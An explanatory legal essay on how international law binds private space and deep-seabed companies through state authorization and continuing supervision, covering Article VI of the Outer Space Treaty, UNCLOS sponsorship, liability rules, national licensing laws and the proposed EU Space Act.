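# State authorization and supervision of private companies in space and on the deep seabed, and its use for frontier AI developers

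## How can a treaty between states bind a private company?

International law reaches private companies in outer space and on the deep seabed through state authorization and supervision. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) of 1982 both rely on this method. A satellite operator or a mining firm cannot join either treaty, so a state has to permit the company's activity beforehand, usually with a licence (authorization), and keep watching and controlling it afterwards (continuing supervision). A state that neglects these duties has to answer to other states. The method is also one possible way to govern frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

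When states negotiated the Outer Space Treaty, governments carried out nearly all launches. Commercial providers now account for 70% of launches worldwide, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025), and in 2025 a rocket lifted off about every 28 hours. Rules that applied only to government agencies would not cover most launches today.

### Why a company's conduct is not the state's own

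A treaty creates duties for the states that join it. The United States, for instance, has never joined UNCLOS, so the convention does not bind it as a treaty. A company is created under national law, and it generally has to obey a treaty provision only once a statute, licence or contract makes that provision a duty of the company.

Suppose a company does something a treaty forbids. The test for whether a state has broken the treaty comes from articles that the UN's International Law Commission (2007), a body of jurists that codifies international law, adopted in 2001. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution means treating what a person or body did as an act of the state. A state can act only through people, so the law has to define whose actions count as the state's.

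The conduct of ministries, courts, police forces and local governments counts as the state's own, even when their officials exceed their powers, but the conduct of private persons and companies ordinarily does not. The Commission reasoned that responsibility should follow what the state does as an organization, and that the law should recognize the autonomy of people who act on their own account. The main exceptions are when a company exercises governmental authority under national law, when it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and when the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

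Courts have read these exceptions narrowly. The United States paid and equipped the contras, the rebels who fought Nicaragua's government in the 1980s, but the International Court of Justice still refused to treat everything they did as American conduct. State ownership of a company is not enough either. The Commission cites a case in which a state-owned oil company's seizure of property did not count as an act of the state, because there was no proof that the state had used its ownership to direct the seizure. If even full ownership can be insufficient, a company's registration in a country is certainly not enough.

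A state can be responsible for failing to prevent or stop private conduct, even when that conduct does not count as its own act. In the Tehran embassy case, militants seized the United States embassy in Iran in 1979. The International Court of Justice did not need to treat the militants as Iran's agents to hold Iran responsible, because Iran had a duty to protect the embassy and its authorities had failed to take appropriate steps. Iran's breach in this first phase consisted entirely of its government's inaction. Iran's leaders later endorsed the occupation and chose to prolong it, and from then on the Court treated the occupation itself as Iran's act.

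Treaties on private activity deliberately bind companies indirectly. They require the state to regulate companies, and the state applies the substance of the treaty to them through national law. In its advisory opinion *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) said that treaty rules become effective for companies because states must use their power over the companies that have their nationality or are under their control. A treaty has little effect on a company if the state stays outside it, joins but passes no law, or passes a law but does not enforce it.

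### What exactly the state owes

A duty to regulate could be an obligation of result or an obligation of conduct. Under an obligation of result, the state promises an outcome. If a treaty commits its parties to enact a uniform law, a party that has not enacted it is in breach, however hard its government tried, and the Commission adds that no other party has to show any harm. An obligation of conduct requires only effort, so the state is in breach if its effort was not good enough.

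This standard of effort is called due diligence. The state must take adequate steps to prevent a breach or a harm, but it need not guarantee success. The International Court of Justice explained part of what this involves in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, in a passage that ITLOS quotes. A state must adopt appropriate rules and exercise "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", which includes monitoring private operators. A government that passes an excellent statute but never inspects anyone has therefore not been diligent. If it has legislated and inspected properly, however, it has not breached its duty even when a company breaks the rules and does serious damage.

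Due diligence is a compromise. States could not reasonably guarantee that every company will behave well, but a treaty that made them responsible for none of their companies' conduct would achieve little. Due diligence requires states to make an adequate effort, and what counts as adequate varies with the risk of the activity and with what people know about it at the time.

A state's primary obligations are what it has to do, such as license or inspect a company, while its liability is what follows from a breach, typically a duty to pay compensation. English legal texts blur the two by using "responsibility" for both. Under UNCLOS, states have "the responsibility to ensure" that mining follows the rules, which means they have an obligation. The Spanish text makes this clearer with *estarán obligados* ("shall be obliged"). Elsewhere, the treaty pairs "responsibility" with "liability" for damage,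 and there "responsibility" refers to the consequences of a breach.

A state can breach a treaty without owing compensation. For example, a government that sponsors a seabed miner without passing a mining law has breached its primary obligation from the start, but under UNCLOS it is liable only if damage occurs and its own failure caused that damage. International law has no general rule on whether a breach requires damage. According to the International Law Commission, that depends on the obligation. Treaties can also require compensation for lawful conduct, so it is worth checking what triggers any liability clause.

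### The two regimes

The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force that October. It leaves outer space free for all states to explore and use, and forbids any state to appropriate it (United Nations 2002). Under Article VI, private activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party to the Treaty". The treaty does not define the appropriate state or create an international body to issue or review licences, so each government designs its own system. Article VI also makes states internationally responsible for "national activities" in space, whether agencies or companies carry them out. Lawyers disagree about whether this turns a company's conduct into the state's own. Article VII separately makes the launching state liable for damage. A launching state is one that launches an object, procures the launch,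 or provides the territory or facility for it.

Part XI of UNCLOS governs mining in the Area, which is the seabed and its subsoil beyond the limits of national jurisdiction. The treaty declares the Area and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind". According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026), this means that no state may claim sovereignty there, use must be peaceful, and mining must benefit mankind as a whole, with particular regard to developing states and an equitable sharing of the proceeds. Article 137 (reprinted in IMOA's *Article 136*) bars companies as well as states from appropriating any part of the Area. Under the same article, all rights in the minerals belong to mankind, on whose behalf an international organization acts.

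That organization is the International Seabed Authority, in Kingston, Jamaica, and every party to UNCLOS is automatically a member. A private company that wants to explore or mine needs a contract with the Authority, which makes it a contractor. It also needs a sponsoring state, which is a party to UNCLOS that backs its application and must ensure that the company obeys the rules. The contract binds the company directly, which nothing in the Outer Space Treaty does.

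The regimes differ because of who holds the rights. The minerals of the Area belong to humankind and the Authority acts on humankind's behalf, so a miner can seek permission from the Authority. Nobody holds orbital space in that way. States are free to use it, and a company shares that freedom through the state that licenses it.

### Two invented companies

Tern Orbital, an invented company based in state A, wants to launch an imaging satellite from state B. It applies to state A's regulator for a licence to operate the satellite. State A is the obvious candidate for the appropriate state because Tern is based there, though the treaty does not settle the point. The regulator decides under national law what to require of Tern, and the treaty gives hardly any detail about what those requirements should be.

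The launch firm in state B needs permission from its own government. State B has its own reason to be careful, because a launch from its territory makes it liable as a launching state for damage that the satellite or its parts do to other states or their nationals. State A may also be a launching state if it counts as having procured the launch. States coordinate Tern's radio frequencies separately, through the International Telecommunication Union. The state that enters the satellite in its national register keeps jurisdiction and control over it in orbit.

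Tern never asks an international body for permission to fly. States agree to inform the UN Secretary-General about their space activities, as far as is feasible and practicable, but they are not requesting approval. If the satellite damages another country's spacecraft, the victim's claim under Article VII is against the launching states. National law and the terms of Tern's licence determine whether Tern reimburses those states.

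Corrin Minerals, also invented, wants to explore for polymetallic nodules, lumps on the deep seabed that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. It has the nationality of state C, but investors from state D effectively control it. Both states are parties to UNCLOS. Corrin needs no sponsor for a preliminary search, which the treaty calls prospecting. To explore, it needs sponsorship from both states, because exploration brings exclusive rights to a site.

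Either government may refuse, since ITLOS found nothing in UNCLOS that obliges a state to sponsor anyone. If state C wanted to explore in its own name, it would need no sponsor, because the treaty already binds it. Sponsorship is therefore probably best understood as a way to bring companies, which the treaty does not bind directly, under its rules.

With its sponsors in place, Corrin submits a plan of work to the Authority. The Legal and Technical Commission, whose 41 members are elected by the Authority's Council, reviews the application, and the 36-member Council decides on it. Corrin then signs an exploration contract, which lets it study the deposit and test collecting equipment. It must send the Authority annual reports, which the Commission examines. Corrin needs a further contract to recover nodules commercially, a stage called exploitation. The exploration rules for nodules date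 from 2000, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the Authority's members were still negotiating the exploitation rules in July 2026.

If Corrin breaks its contract and damages the seabed, it bears the main liability, for the actual amount of the damage. States C and D pay only if they failed in their own duties and the claimant proves that this failure caused the damage. A sponsor that has adopted reasonably appropriate laws and administrative measures owes nothing for its contractor's breach. Both the space and seabed regimes work by making governments regulate, but they differ greatly in who a victim would first ask for compensation, which is a state for damage from Tern's satellite and the company itself for damage from Corrin's collector.

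| | Private satellite (Outer Space Treaty) | Private seabed exploration (UNCLOS, Part XI) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who permits?** | The appropriate state, under its national law; the state of the launch site usually licenses the launch | The sponsoring state or states, by sponsorship, and the Authority, by contract |
| **Who supervises?** | The appropriate state | The Authority, with a duty on sponsoring states to assist it and to ensure compliance |
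| **Who answers for a breach?** | The state, for national activities and for its own failure to supervise; launching states also pay for damage, with or without such a failure; the company answers under national law | The contractor, for damage from its wrongful acts; a sponsoring state, for damage that its own failure caused; the Authority, for damage from its own wrongful acts |

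## What does Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty require?

Article VI has three sentences. The first makes each party responsible for its "national activities" in space, public or private, and for assuring that they conform to the treaty. The second requires parties to authorize and supervise private activities. The third makes an international organization, such as the European Space Agency, responsible for its own compliance, together with those of its members that are parties. Such organizations cannot join the treaty themselves because it is open only to states.

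Most of the argument over Article VI concerns its first two sentences. The negotiators left "national activities", "appropriate" and "continuing supervision" undefined, possibly because a loose text was easier for the two superpowers to sign.

### A Soviet text that admitted American companies

The Soviet Union at first wanted to keep companies out of space. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Report of the Legal Sub-Committee on the Work of Its First Session* (1962) reprints a Soviet draft that reserved every space activity "solely and exclusively" to states. The session ended in June 1962 without agreement on any proposal. The United States wanted to keep private space activity possible, though according to von der Dunk's *The Origins of Authorisation* (2011) it did not expect companies to take it up soon. Even for communications satellites, the first commercial use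 of space, it set up a government-driven monopoly, the Comsat Corporation.

The two sides compromised in a declaration that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1963. The declaration let companies operate in space if a state was responsible for what they did and authorized and supervised them. Von der Dunk sums this up as "private activity but public responsibility". Article VI repeats the relevant principle of the declaration almost word for word.

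The 1966 treaty negotiations included only a short discussion of private activity. The Soviet draft contained the provision, and the American draft had no equivalent. The American delegate accepted the Soviet wording once "non-governmental bodies corporate" was changed to "non-governmental entities", according to a 1967 account by two NASA lawyers, Paul Dembling and Daniel Arons, which Völkerrechtsblog quotes.

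The text that the negotiators accepted on 1 August 1966, reprinted in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966), still gave the duty to supervise to "the State concerned", the phrase used in the 1963 declaration. The final treaty gives it to "the appropriate State Party to the Treaty". The new wording limits the duty to states that have joined the treaty, and "appropriate" implies that there is some test for picking the right one.

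### Which activities are "national"?

The first sentence of Article VI applies only to "national" activities. Von der Dunk describes three schools of thought on what "national" covers.

Some scholars read "national activities" as the activities of a state's nationals, including its companies. They cite Article IX, which requires a state to consult others before a potentially harmful activity planned by "it or its nationals". This reading is simple, but Article IX can also support the opposite conclusion. The drafters used the word "nationals" there and not in Article VI, so they may have meant something different by "national activities".

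Another school holds that a state is responsible for exactly those activities for which it is the launching state, so that responsibility under Article VI and liability under Article VII always fall on the same governments. This view works poorly when a satellite is sold. If Tern Orbital, the invented company from state A, sells its orbiting satellite to an operator in state E, state E would bear no responsibility for a satellite that its own company now runs, because it had no part in the launch. States A and B would be responsible for an operator over which they may have no power.

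The remaining school ties responsibility to jurisdiction, meaning a state's legal power to regulate. On this view, a state is responsible for space activities conducted by its nationals or from its territory, because it can lawfully control them. The 1979 Moon Agreement supports this reading because it largely repeats Article VI but refers to non-governmental entities under a state's "jurisdiction". However, few states have joined that agreement, and none of them is a major space power.

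Jurisdiction is probably the best of the three readings, because it would be odd to hold a government responsible for conduct it had no legal means of stopping. National practice also supports this reading. Von der Dunk returned to the question in *Scoping National Space Law* (2019), using more than two dozen national space laws to narrow the range of plausible meanings. He concluded that the activities states must authorize include nearly everything under their jurisdiction, as Stotler reports in *Interpretation as Creation* (2025). The drawback of this reading is that several states will often be responsible for the same satellite.

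### Does the state answer for every private breach?

Suppose a licensed company secretly tests a weapon on the Moon, which Article IV forbids. Its government examined the mission thoroughly before licensing it and monitored it as well as anyone could reasonably expect, but the company deceived the government's inspectors. Has the state broken the treaty?

Under the ordinary rules of attribution, a diligent state is not in breach when a private company violates the treaty. The space lawyer Bin Cheng argued that Article VI changes those rules so that a company's breach counts directly as a breach by the state, and he called the provision "almost revolutionary" for this reason. Stotler calls Cheng's reading the leading one.

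Cheng's argument from the text depends on the word "and". Article VI makes states responsible for national activities *and* for assuring that those activities conform to the treaty. Many treaties require states to ensure that private parties comply, and such a duty normally requires only due diligence. If Article VI meant no more than that, the words before "and" would add nothing. Cheng also argued that "national activities" cannot mean only official activities, because states already answer for those under general international law and the reference to non-governmental entities would then be superfluous.

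While the treaty was being drafted, the Soviet Union gave up its proposed ban on private activity in space in exchange for a rule that states would answer for such activity. The Soviet jurists Gennady Zhukov and Yuri Kolosov, quoted in Völkerrechtsblog, later wrote that admitting companies to space was a state's internal affair but that international responsibility still rested "entirely with the state".

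The main challenge comes from Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat. In a 2010 book, he applied the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies how to interpret treaties, and concluded that "national activities" means the activities of the nation. A private activity qualifies only if the ordinary rules already attribute it to the state. Many lawyers similarly read Article II's ban on "national appropriation" as a ban on acquisition by states. Steven Bartz, another critic, points out that "national" appears only in the first sentence of Article VI, while the second refers only to the "activities" of non-governmental entities. On this reading, the state would be fully responsible for its own activities but would only have to authorize and supervise private ones.

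Cheng's point about superfluous words is a weaker objection to this than it first appears, because the International Law Commission did not finish codifying the rules of attribution until 2001. In 1967, states therefore had some reason to spell out that they could not escape responsibility by using a private contractor.

Schmeichel's reading does create a loophole, because the duty to assure conformity with the treaty also applies only to "national activities". It would not reach purely private missions, which now make up most space activity. Völkerrechtsblog's article argues that the practical gap is small. A state still cannot lawfully authorize a company to do what the treaty forbids the state to do, and if it misses a violation, others can accuse it of poor supervision. That covers most cases, but not those where a company deceives a careful regulator. In such a case, the state is in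 breach on Cheng's reading, but probably not on Schmeichel's.

More scholars support Cheng's reading, and it makes better sense of the 1963 bargain, but some of the evidence from state practice is weaker than its supporters suggest. A broad licensing law shows that a government accepts a duty to regulate companies, but not that it agrees to treat each company's breach as its own. Stotler thinks that lawyers can correctly apply the same rules of interpretation and still reach opposite results, so that the choice between them is partly one of policy.

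The choice also affects who makes new space law. Customary international law comes from what states do and accept as law. The legal scholar M. J. Durkee argues that if private missions count as national ones, a company can assert a legal rule and act on it, and its conduct can be treated as state practice if its government stays silent. A government may want responsibility for its companies without wanting their conduct to shape international law.

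### Which state is "appropriate"?

Tern Orbital is a company from state A that launches from state B. If it controls its satellite from state F, all three states could plausibly claim to be the "appropriate" state under Article VI. In *Authorization of Space Activities*, short expert statements by Aoki, Jah and Hobe support different answers. Stephan Hobe assigns the licensing duty to the launching state, which here certainly includes state B. Setsuko Aoki holds that when a private person commits an internationally wrongful act in space, the state of nationality is responsible regardless of its own space law. On her view, state A would be responsible for such an act by Tern even if it had no statute covering the company.

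The launch state has a claim because it can physically prevent the mission and will be liable if something goes wrong, but it loses most of its leverage once the satellite has separated from the rocket. For as long as Tern exists, State A can fine it, alter its licence or order it to move the satellite, so State A is better placed to continue supervising. State F can inspect the control room and shut it down. The state that registers the satellite also has a claim, because Article VIII gives it jurisdiction and control over the object in orbit.

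Cheng would hold a state responsible for any activity it has legal authority to control, unless another state has a stronger jurisdictional link. This test works only if governments agree on whose link is stronger. Von der Dunk is less worried about overlapping jurisdiction, because states deal with it in many other fields. Overlap is safer than a gap in jurisdiction, but if three governments have jurisdiction, each could assume that another is supervising.

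Software may add another candidate for the appropriate state. Operators already use AI to avoid collisions and to take satellites out of orbit. Wedenig and Nelson (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, argue that Article VI is open enough to include the software developer's state, and that this state is generally best placed to supervise how the developer builds the system. This would extend Article VI considerably, since most people probably wouldn't call writing software on Earth an activity in outer space.

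### How much supervision is "continuing"?

In the collection by Aoki and colleagues, the orbital-debris researcher Moriba Jah reads "continuing supervision" literally, to mean that states must watch every activity critically and without interruption. He is certain that no government can do this, and that the growing number of satellites makes it harder. He recommends that states refuse to authorize any company that does not supply the data they need to supervise it.

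Laura Montgomery, an American space lawyer, interprets Article VI much less strictly in Ground Based Space Matters' *By the Outer Space Treaty's Own Terms, The U.S. Complies*. She thinks each country may choose its own form of supervision. Some agencies inspect annually, others oversee an industry every day, and some get involved only after an accident.

Jah's standard would put every spacefaring state in breach, which suggests that governments never understood the duty that way. But it is hard to say that an agency supervises continuously if it gets involved only after an accident. In a comment on Völkerrechtsblog's article, the law professor Márquez Carrasco takes a middle position and treats the duty as one of due diligence, which the state fulfils largely by making companies assess their own risks and report on them. On any of these views except perhaps Montgomery's, a government fails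 in its duty if it issues a licence but keeps no way to check compliance or enforce the terms.

### Can American regulators enforce Article VI by themselves?

This question became practical when American companies proposed missions that no agency had a clear mandate to oversee. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and reviews their cargo. In 1999 it withheld a favourable review from INTRASPACE, which planned a nuclear-powered space tug, because it could not identify an agency with continuing control over the tug in orbit. In 2016 the FAA approved a lunar mission by Moon Express, reasoning that its ability to enforce the promises in the company's application satisfied Article VI. It warned, however, that future missions might require Congress to give it more authority.

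Montgomery (2018), in *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity*, argues that Article VI gives the FAA no power to keep a company out of space. Her argument relies on the American doctrine of self-executing treaties. The US Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but courts distinguish provisions that operate as domestic law immediately from those that oblige the country to do something later. Provisions of the second kind bind nobody inside the United States until Congress legislates.

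In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court considered a clause of the UN Charter in which each member "undertakes to comply" with decisions of the International Court of Justice. It held that the clause was not self-executing, and that the president could not give it domestic effect by memorandum. Montgomery finds the same forward-looking language in Article VI, under which private activities "shall require" authorization. Congress still has to decide what form authorization takes, how often to supervise, and which agency does it. She concludes that where Congress has not made these choices, a company may fly without authorization for its activities in orbit.

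The FAA's best reply is that it is enforcing an American statute. If a payload needs no other licence, Congress allows the agency to stop a launch that would jeopardize, among other things, a US foreign policy interest. Putting the country in breach of a treaty seems a fairly clear example. Montgomery answers that if the president's constitutional role in foreign policy was not enough in *Medellín*, the FAA's foreign policy mandate cannot be enough either. The comparison is imperfect, because the president had no statute to rely on in that case and the FAA does. Her stronger point is that Congress deliberately withheld authority over activities in orbit, so even if the FAA may block a launch, it does not follow that it may supervise what happens afterwards.

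Dembling, who was NASA's general counsel and a member of the American delegation, wrote in 1967 that Article VI prohibits "strictly private, unregulated activity" in space as a matter of treaty obligation. Montgomery objects that he did not address whether the provision was self-executing. The two claims are compatible, because her 2018 paper concerns what agencies may do under American law and expressly leaves aside what the United States owes other countries. A state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. If Congress leaves a gap and the agencies may not fill it, a company could therefore be operating legally under American law while the United States is in breach of the treaty.

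Montgomery denies in her blog post that there would be a breach. She also argues that the treaty lets each country decide which activities need authorization, and that nobody would demand a licence for playing the harp in orbit. This is the weakest part of her case, because Article VI refers to "the activities of non-governmental entities" without exempting any. Countries can choose the form and frequency of oversight, but it is much harder to justify exempting a whole industry, such as asteroid mining, under the article's wording. Playing the harp can easily be treated as part of a mission that a government has already licensed. The White House took a different view from Montgomery's in 2016, when it told Congress that existing rules gave no clear way to meet the country's Article VI obligations for the new kinds of mission.

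### Who pays for damage?

Disputes about Article VI matter less when a space object injures someone or destroys property, because the launching states are liable under Article VII in any case. A government may have to pay compensation even if it licensed and supervised a company faultlessly.

Article VII does not specify whether the victim must prove fault. In 1962 the United States had proposed that victims not have to prove fault. In July 1966 India suggested changing "internationally liable" to "absolutely liable", but the negotiators kept the original word and left the details to a later agreement, which became the 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects (the Liability Convention).

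The convention sets different liability standards for damage on Earth and in space. For damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, liability is absolute, so the launching state pays even if it took every precaution. Its liability is reduced or removed only to the extent that the claimant's side caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence, and only if its own activity complied with international law. For damage elsewhere to another state's spacecraft, or to people or property on board, the launching state pays only if the damage was its fault or the fault of persons for whom it is responsible. The difference is easy to justify because people on the ground have not chosen to take part in spaceflight and can do little to protect themselves, whereas two satellite operators expose each other to similar risks. But the convention does not define fault, and it may be very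 hard to establish who was to blame for a collision in orbit.

If Tern's satellite came down on a town in another country, that country could claim full compensation from either state A or state B, provided both were launching states. The two would then divide the cost. The victims' government normally brings the claim through diplomatic channels, and the victims do not have to sue in foreign courts first. If negotiations fail, either side can ask for a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to that. The convention does not cover damage to a launching state's own nationals, who have to rely on domestic law.

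The best-known claim concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor. It fell out of orbit in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada searched for the debris with American help and later claimed about C$6 million from the Soviet Union, which was part of what the operation had cost. Because liability for damage on the ground is absolute, Canada did not need to show that Soviet engineers had made a mistake, but it had to argue that radioactive fragments on sparsely inhabited land amounted to damage to property.

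Nobody ruled on that argument, because the two governments settled in 1981. The Soviet Union paid a sum usually given as C$3 million, about half of the claim, without admitting liability. Cosmos 954 belonged to a government, so the case did not test how a state would respond to a claim over a company's satellite. Under the convention, Canada would have had the same claim against the launching state if a company had owned the satellite.

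## How do states license and supervise private space operators?

According to Stephan Hobe's statement in the collection by Aoki and colleagues, about 25 countries have passed space laws to carry out their duties under Article VI, and their licence conditions differ. The European Parliament's *Safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities in the Union* (2025) reports that 13 EU members have such laws and predicts that more will follow.

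Most states regulate space activities on their own territory as well as those of their citizens and companies abroad. Setsuko Aoki notes in the same collection that some regulate only one or the other, so a company operating abroad can be outside the laws of both its home state and the host state. Suppose Tern Orbital, the invented company from state A, steers its satellite from a control room in state F. If state A regulates only activities on its territory and state F regulates only its own nationals, neither law requires Tern to hold a licence to operate the satellite.

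### Four national systems

The United States requires a licence for any launch or re-entry on its territory, and for those that American citizens or companies carry out elsewhere. The FAA conducts four reviews before it grants a licence. One covers national security and foreign policy, including the country's treaty obligations. The others cover the danger to the public, the effect on the environment, and the payload.

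Britain's Space Industry Act 2018 covers anyone who carries out spaceflight activities from the United Kingdom, while its Outer Space Act 1986 still covers British nationals and companies operating from abroad. France's Space Operations Act of 2008 has a similar scope. It applies to every launch from French territory, including Europe's main launch site in French Guiana, whatever the operator's nationality. French operators also need authorization to launch from other countries or to control a satellite in orbit.

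Japan's Space Activities Act of 2016 is narrower. As enacted, it requires permission to control a satellite only if the control facility is in Japan, so a Japanese company that controls its satellite from another country does not need that permission. Japan could still be responsible for such a company under Aoki's reading of Article VI, even though the government had never examined the company.

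National laws also often require companies to hold insurance and to reimburse the government for anything it has to pay as a launching state (an indemnity). An unlimited indemnity protects taxpayers only if the company can pay, and few satellite companies could pay for a disaster. The German law firm Heuking (2025) points out that potentially unlimited liability is also much harder to insure, and argues that private operators need a clear and uniform limit on what the state can claim back from them.

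France caps the indemnity an operator owes the state, unless the operator caused the damage deliberately. British licences can also include a cap. An American launch company has to cover the maximum probable loss that the FAA calculates, up to $500 million for claims by third parties. Congress created a further layer of government cover in 1988 and has repeatedly renewed it. These limits subsidize operators by leaving taxpayers with the cost of a very large accident. The subsidy is fairly easy to defend, because the state would owe the foreign victims compensation anyway and a bankrupt company could not reimburse it.

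After launch, a government's most useful powers are probably those that let it change what the operator does. Under the 1986 Act, British ministers can order a company that is breaking the rules to stop its activity or dispose of the satellite. Several laws also require the government's consent before the licence or the satellite passes to someone else. Without that rule, a company could pass the government's checks on its finances and competence, then sell the satellite to a buyer that would fail them.

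| | Who needs permission | Main tests | Insurance and indemnity | Powers after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Anyone launching or re-entering in the country; Americans who do so abroad; separate licences for radio and remote sensing | Security and foreign policy; public safety; environment; payload | Launch company covers the maximum probable loss; government may cover a further layer | Inspection, suspension, revocation, fines; consent before control of a radio licence changes hands |
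| **United Kingdom** | Anyone carrying out spaceflight activities from the UK; British nationals and companies abroad | Safety of people and property; treaty obligations; national security | Insurance as a licence condition; indemnity to the government, which the licence can cap | Inspection; consent to transfer; orders to stop or to dispose of the satellite |
| **France** | Anyone launching from French territory; French operators abroad | Finances and competence; technical rules; defence interests and treaty obligations | Insurance or another financial guarantee; ceiling on what the state can recover | Inspection; consent to transfer; safety instructions; withdrawal; fines |
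| **Japan** | Anyone launching from Japan, or controlling a satellite from a facility there | Treaty obligations; safe design; a plan for ending the mission | Compulsory cover for launches, with government cover above it; none for operating a satellite | Inspection; correction orders; revocation |
| **EU proposal (2025)** | Operators established in the EU, and those that an EU space company controls; foreign operators must register | Safety; resilience, including cybersecurity; environmental sustainability | No EU liability cap | Inspection; orders; a monitoring officer; fines; suspension; withdrawal |

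### Three American agencies and the space between them

The United States splits the licensing of a mission among several agencies. The FAA licenses launch and re-entry, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses satellites' use of radio, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) licenses private remote sensing, which mostly means photographing the Earth from orbit. If Tern were an American company launching from Florida, its rocket provider would apply to the FAA, and Tern would apply to the FCC for its radio links and to NOAA for its camera.

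This works fairly well for an imaging satellite. But suppose Tern wants to dock with a dead satellite and tow it to another orbit. The FAA would review the tug as cargo before launch, and the FCC would license its radio. NOAA would have no role unless the tug carried a camera that could view the Earth. Congress focused the FAA's mandate on launch and re-entry and the FCC's on communications, so neither law gives its agency general authority over what spacecraft do in between. The same gap caused the FAA's difficulties with INTRASPACE's nuclear tug and Moon Express's lunar lander.

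The FCC has filled part of the gap, because almost every satellite needs a radio. A company that wants frequencies has to satisfy the agency on other matters too, such as whether other operators will be able to track its satellite. This gives the government some control over nearly every commercial mission without a new statute. But it also leaves a communications regulator to judge the safety of orbital operations, and the FCC has much less leverage over a company that doesn't need American frequencies or customers.

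### The proposed EU Space Act

Hobe wants governments to standardize their licensing rules, at least across the EU or the members of the European Space Agency and ideally worldwide, as they have in aviation. The European Commission proposed something close to the EU version in June 2025. Its EU Space Act would set common rules on safety, resilience and environmental sustainability for space companies. National authorities would still issue authorizations, but each member state would have to recognize the others' authorizations on these matters. A state could impose stricter requirements on a company from another member state only if those requirements were objectively necessary and applied to operations or launches on its own territory.

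The Commission's text also covers companies from outside the EU, which would have to enter an EU register before providing space services or satellite data there. The Commission and the EU's space agency, EUSPA, would supervise them, but could inspect premises in another country only if the company consented and the country's government did not object. Even without an inspection, the Commission could fine a company for breaking the rules or remove it from the register, which would shut it out of the European market. For a company with many European customers, that threat may be about as effective as a licence.

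Member states have resisted parts of the plan. In *EU Space Act*, a review of the negotiations, Grace Nacimiento (2026) reports disputes about military and dual-use satellites, spaceports, and how much oversight to centralize in EUSPA. Some governments with established licensing systems think those systems already work and doubt that every area needs common rules.

The Council of the EU's *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026), a May progress report on the draft regulation, reports that negotiators now use "authorisation" only for national licences and call the EU's own check a "certification". They deleted most of the detailed procedure for national authorities and made the state where a launch takes place responsible for certifying it. Every member state still had a formal reservation on the text.

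The report also records that governments want to know how the Act would affect their liability under the space treaties. A member state might have to accept another government's safety check and then, as a launching state, pay for the damage if that check had missed something. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, notes that the draft does not cap companies' liability either.

The Act was still a proposal in late November 2026. Ministers decided on 29 May that it was not ready for adoption and passed it to the Irish presidency of the Council, de Selding reported in *EU Council, as expected, sends proposed EU Space Act back to drawing board*. The EU's space commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, hoped for an agreement in the second half of the year, according to Agence Europe. In November, the European Parliament's industry committee backed the plan by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, and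 supported opening negotiations with the Council, The Brussels Times reported in *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026).

The committee also wants tighter conditions for foreign companies. Under the proposal, the EU can recognize another country's rules as equivalent to its own, which makes it easier for that country's operators to enter the European market. The committee would limit this recognition to four years, with a one-year renewal. It would also grant recognition only if European companies got similar access in return, which would make a safety rule partly a bargaining tool in trade.

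Even a quick agreement would change little at first, because the Commission's version would not apply until two years after it enters into force, and it exempts everything launched before 2030.

### One satellite, from application to disposal

The Commission's draft is detailed enough to show how its rules would apply to a satellite from start to finish. Suppose the draft becomes law unchanged, state A is an EU member, and Tern plans to launch one small imaging satellite in 2031.

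Tern applies to the authority in state A, where it is established. If it wants to launch from or operate in another member state, that state's authority must also authorize it, and the two authorities must coordinate. If Tern hires a launch company from outside the EU, it must show that the company is on the EU register. Tern's application includes a technical file with evidence that the mission meets the common rules. If state A uses specialist technical bodies, one of them examines the file and gives an opinion within six months. The authority must decide within 12 months of receiving the application, not counting time spent waiting for information that Tern has failed to supply.

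The procedure is simpler for large numbers of identical satellites. If Tern wanted to put 40 of them on one rocket, it could apply for a single authorization, and the authority would examine one satellite and approve them all. The authority could then inspect others at random, and would have to withdraw the authorization if it found one that did not comply. This lets an authority with few engineers supervise a much larger fleet, provided it carries out the inspections.

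While the satellite is operating, officials can demand data, enter Tern's control room, copy its records and question its staff. If they find a violation, they can order Tern to stop or to fix the problem by a deadline, and appoint a monitoring officer to oversee the work. They can fine the company, or ask a court or another body to do so. Officials must normally tell Tern their preliminary findings and give it time to respond before they act, but the draft allows interim measures in urgent cases. Each member state sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

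The most severe sanction is withdrawal of the authorization, but a satellite already in orbit stays there, and somebody still has to steer it away from other spacecraft. A sensible authority would probably leave a badly behaved operator in control of the satellite and give it orders. Withdrawal is a much stronger threat against a company that still has satellites on the ground.

Tern's mission ends when the satellite completes its tasks or breaks down, or when Tern decides to stop. In the disposal phase that follows, Tern has to reduce the risk of the satellite breaking up and clear it from its orbit. Controlling a satellite during re-entry counts as a space activity, so the authority continues to supervise Tern. The draft says a satellite's life ends when it is permanently switched off, re-enters the atmosphere or can no longer be controlled. A satellite that stops responding has therefore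 reached the end of its life even if it stays in orbit for decades. Tern can do nothing more with it, and the authority has little left to supervise. The launching states remain liable if it does damage on the ground, but they pay for a collision in orbit only if they, or persons for whom they are responsible, were at fault.

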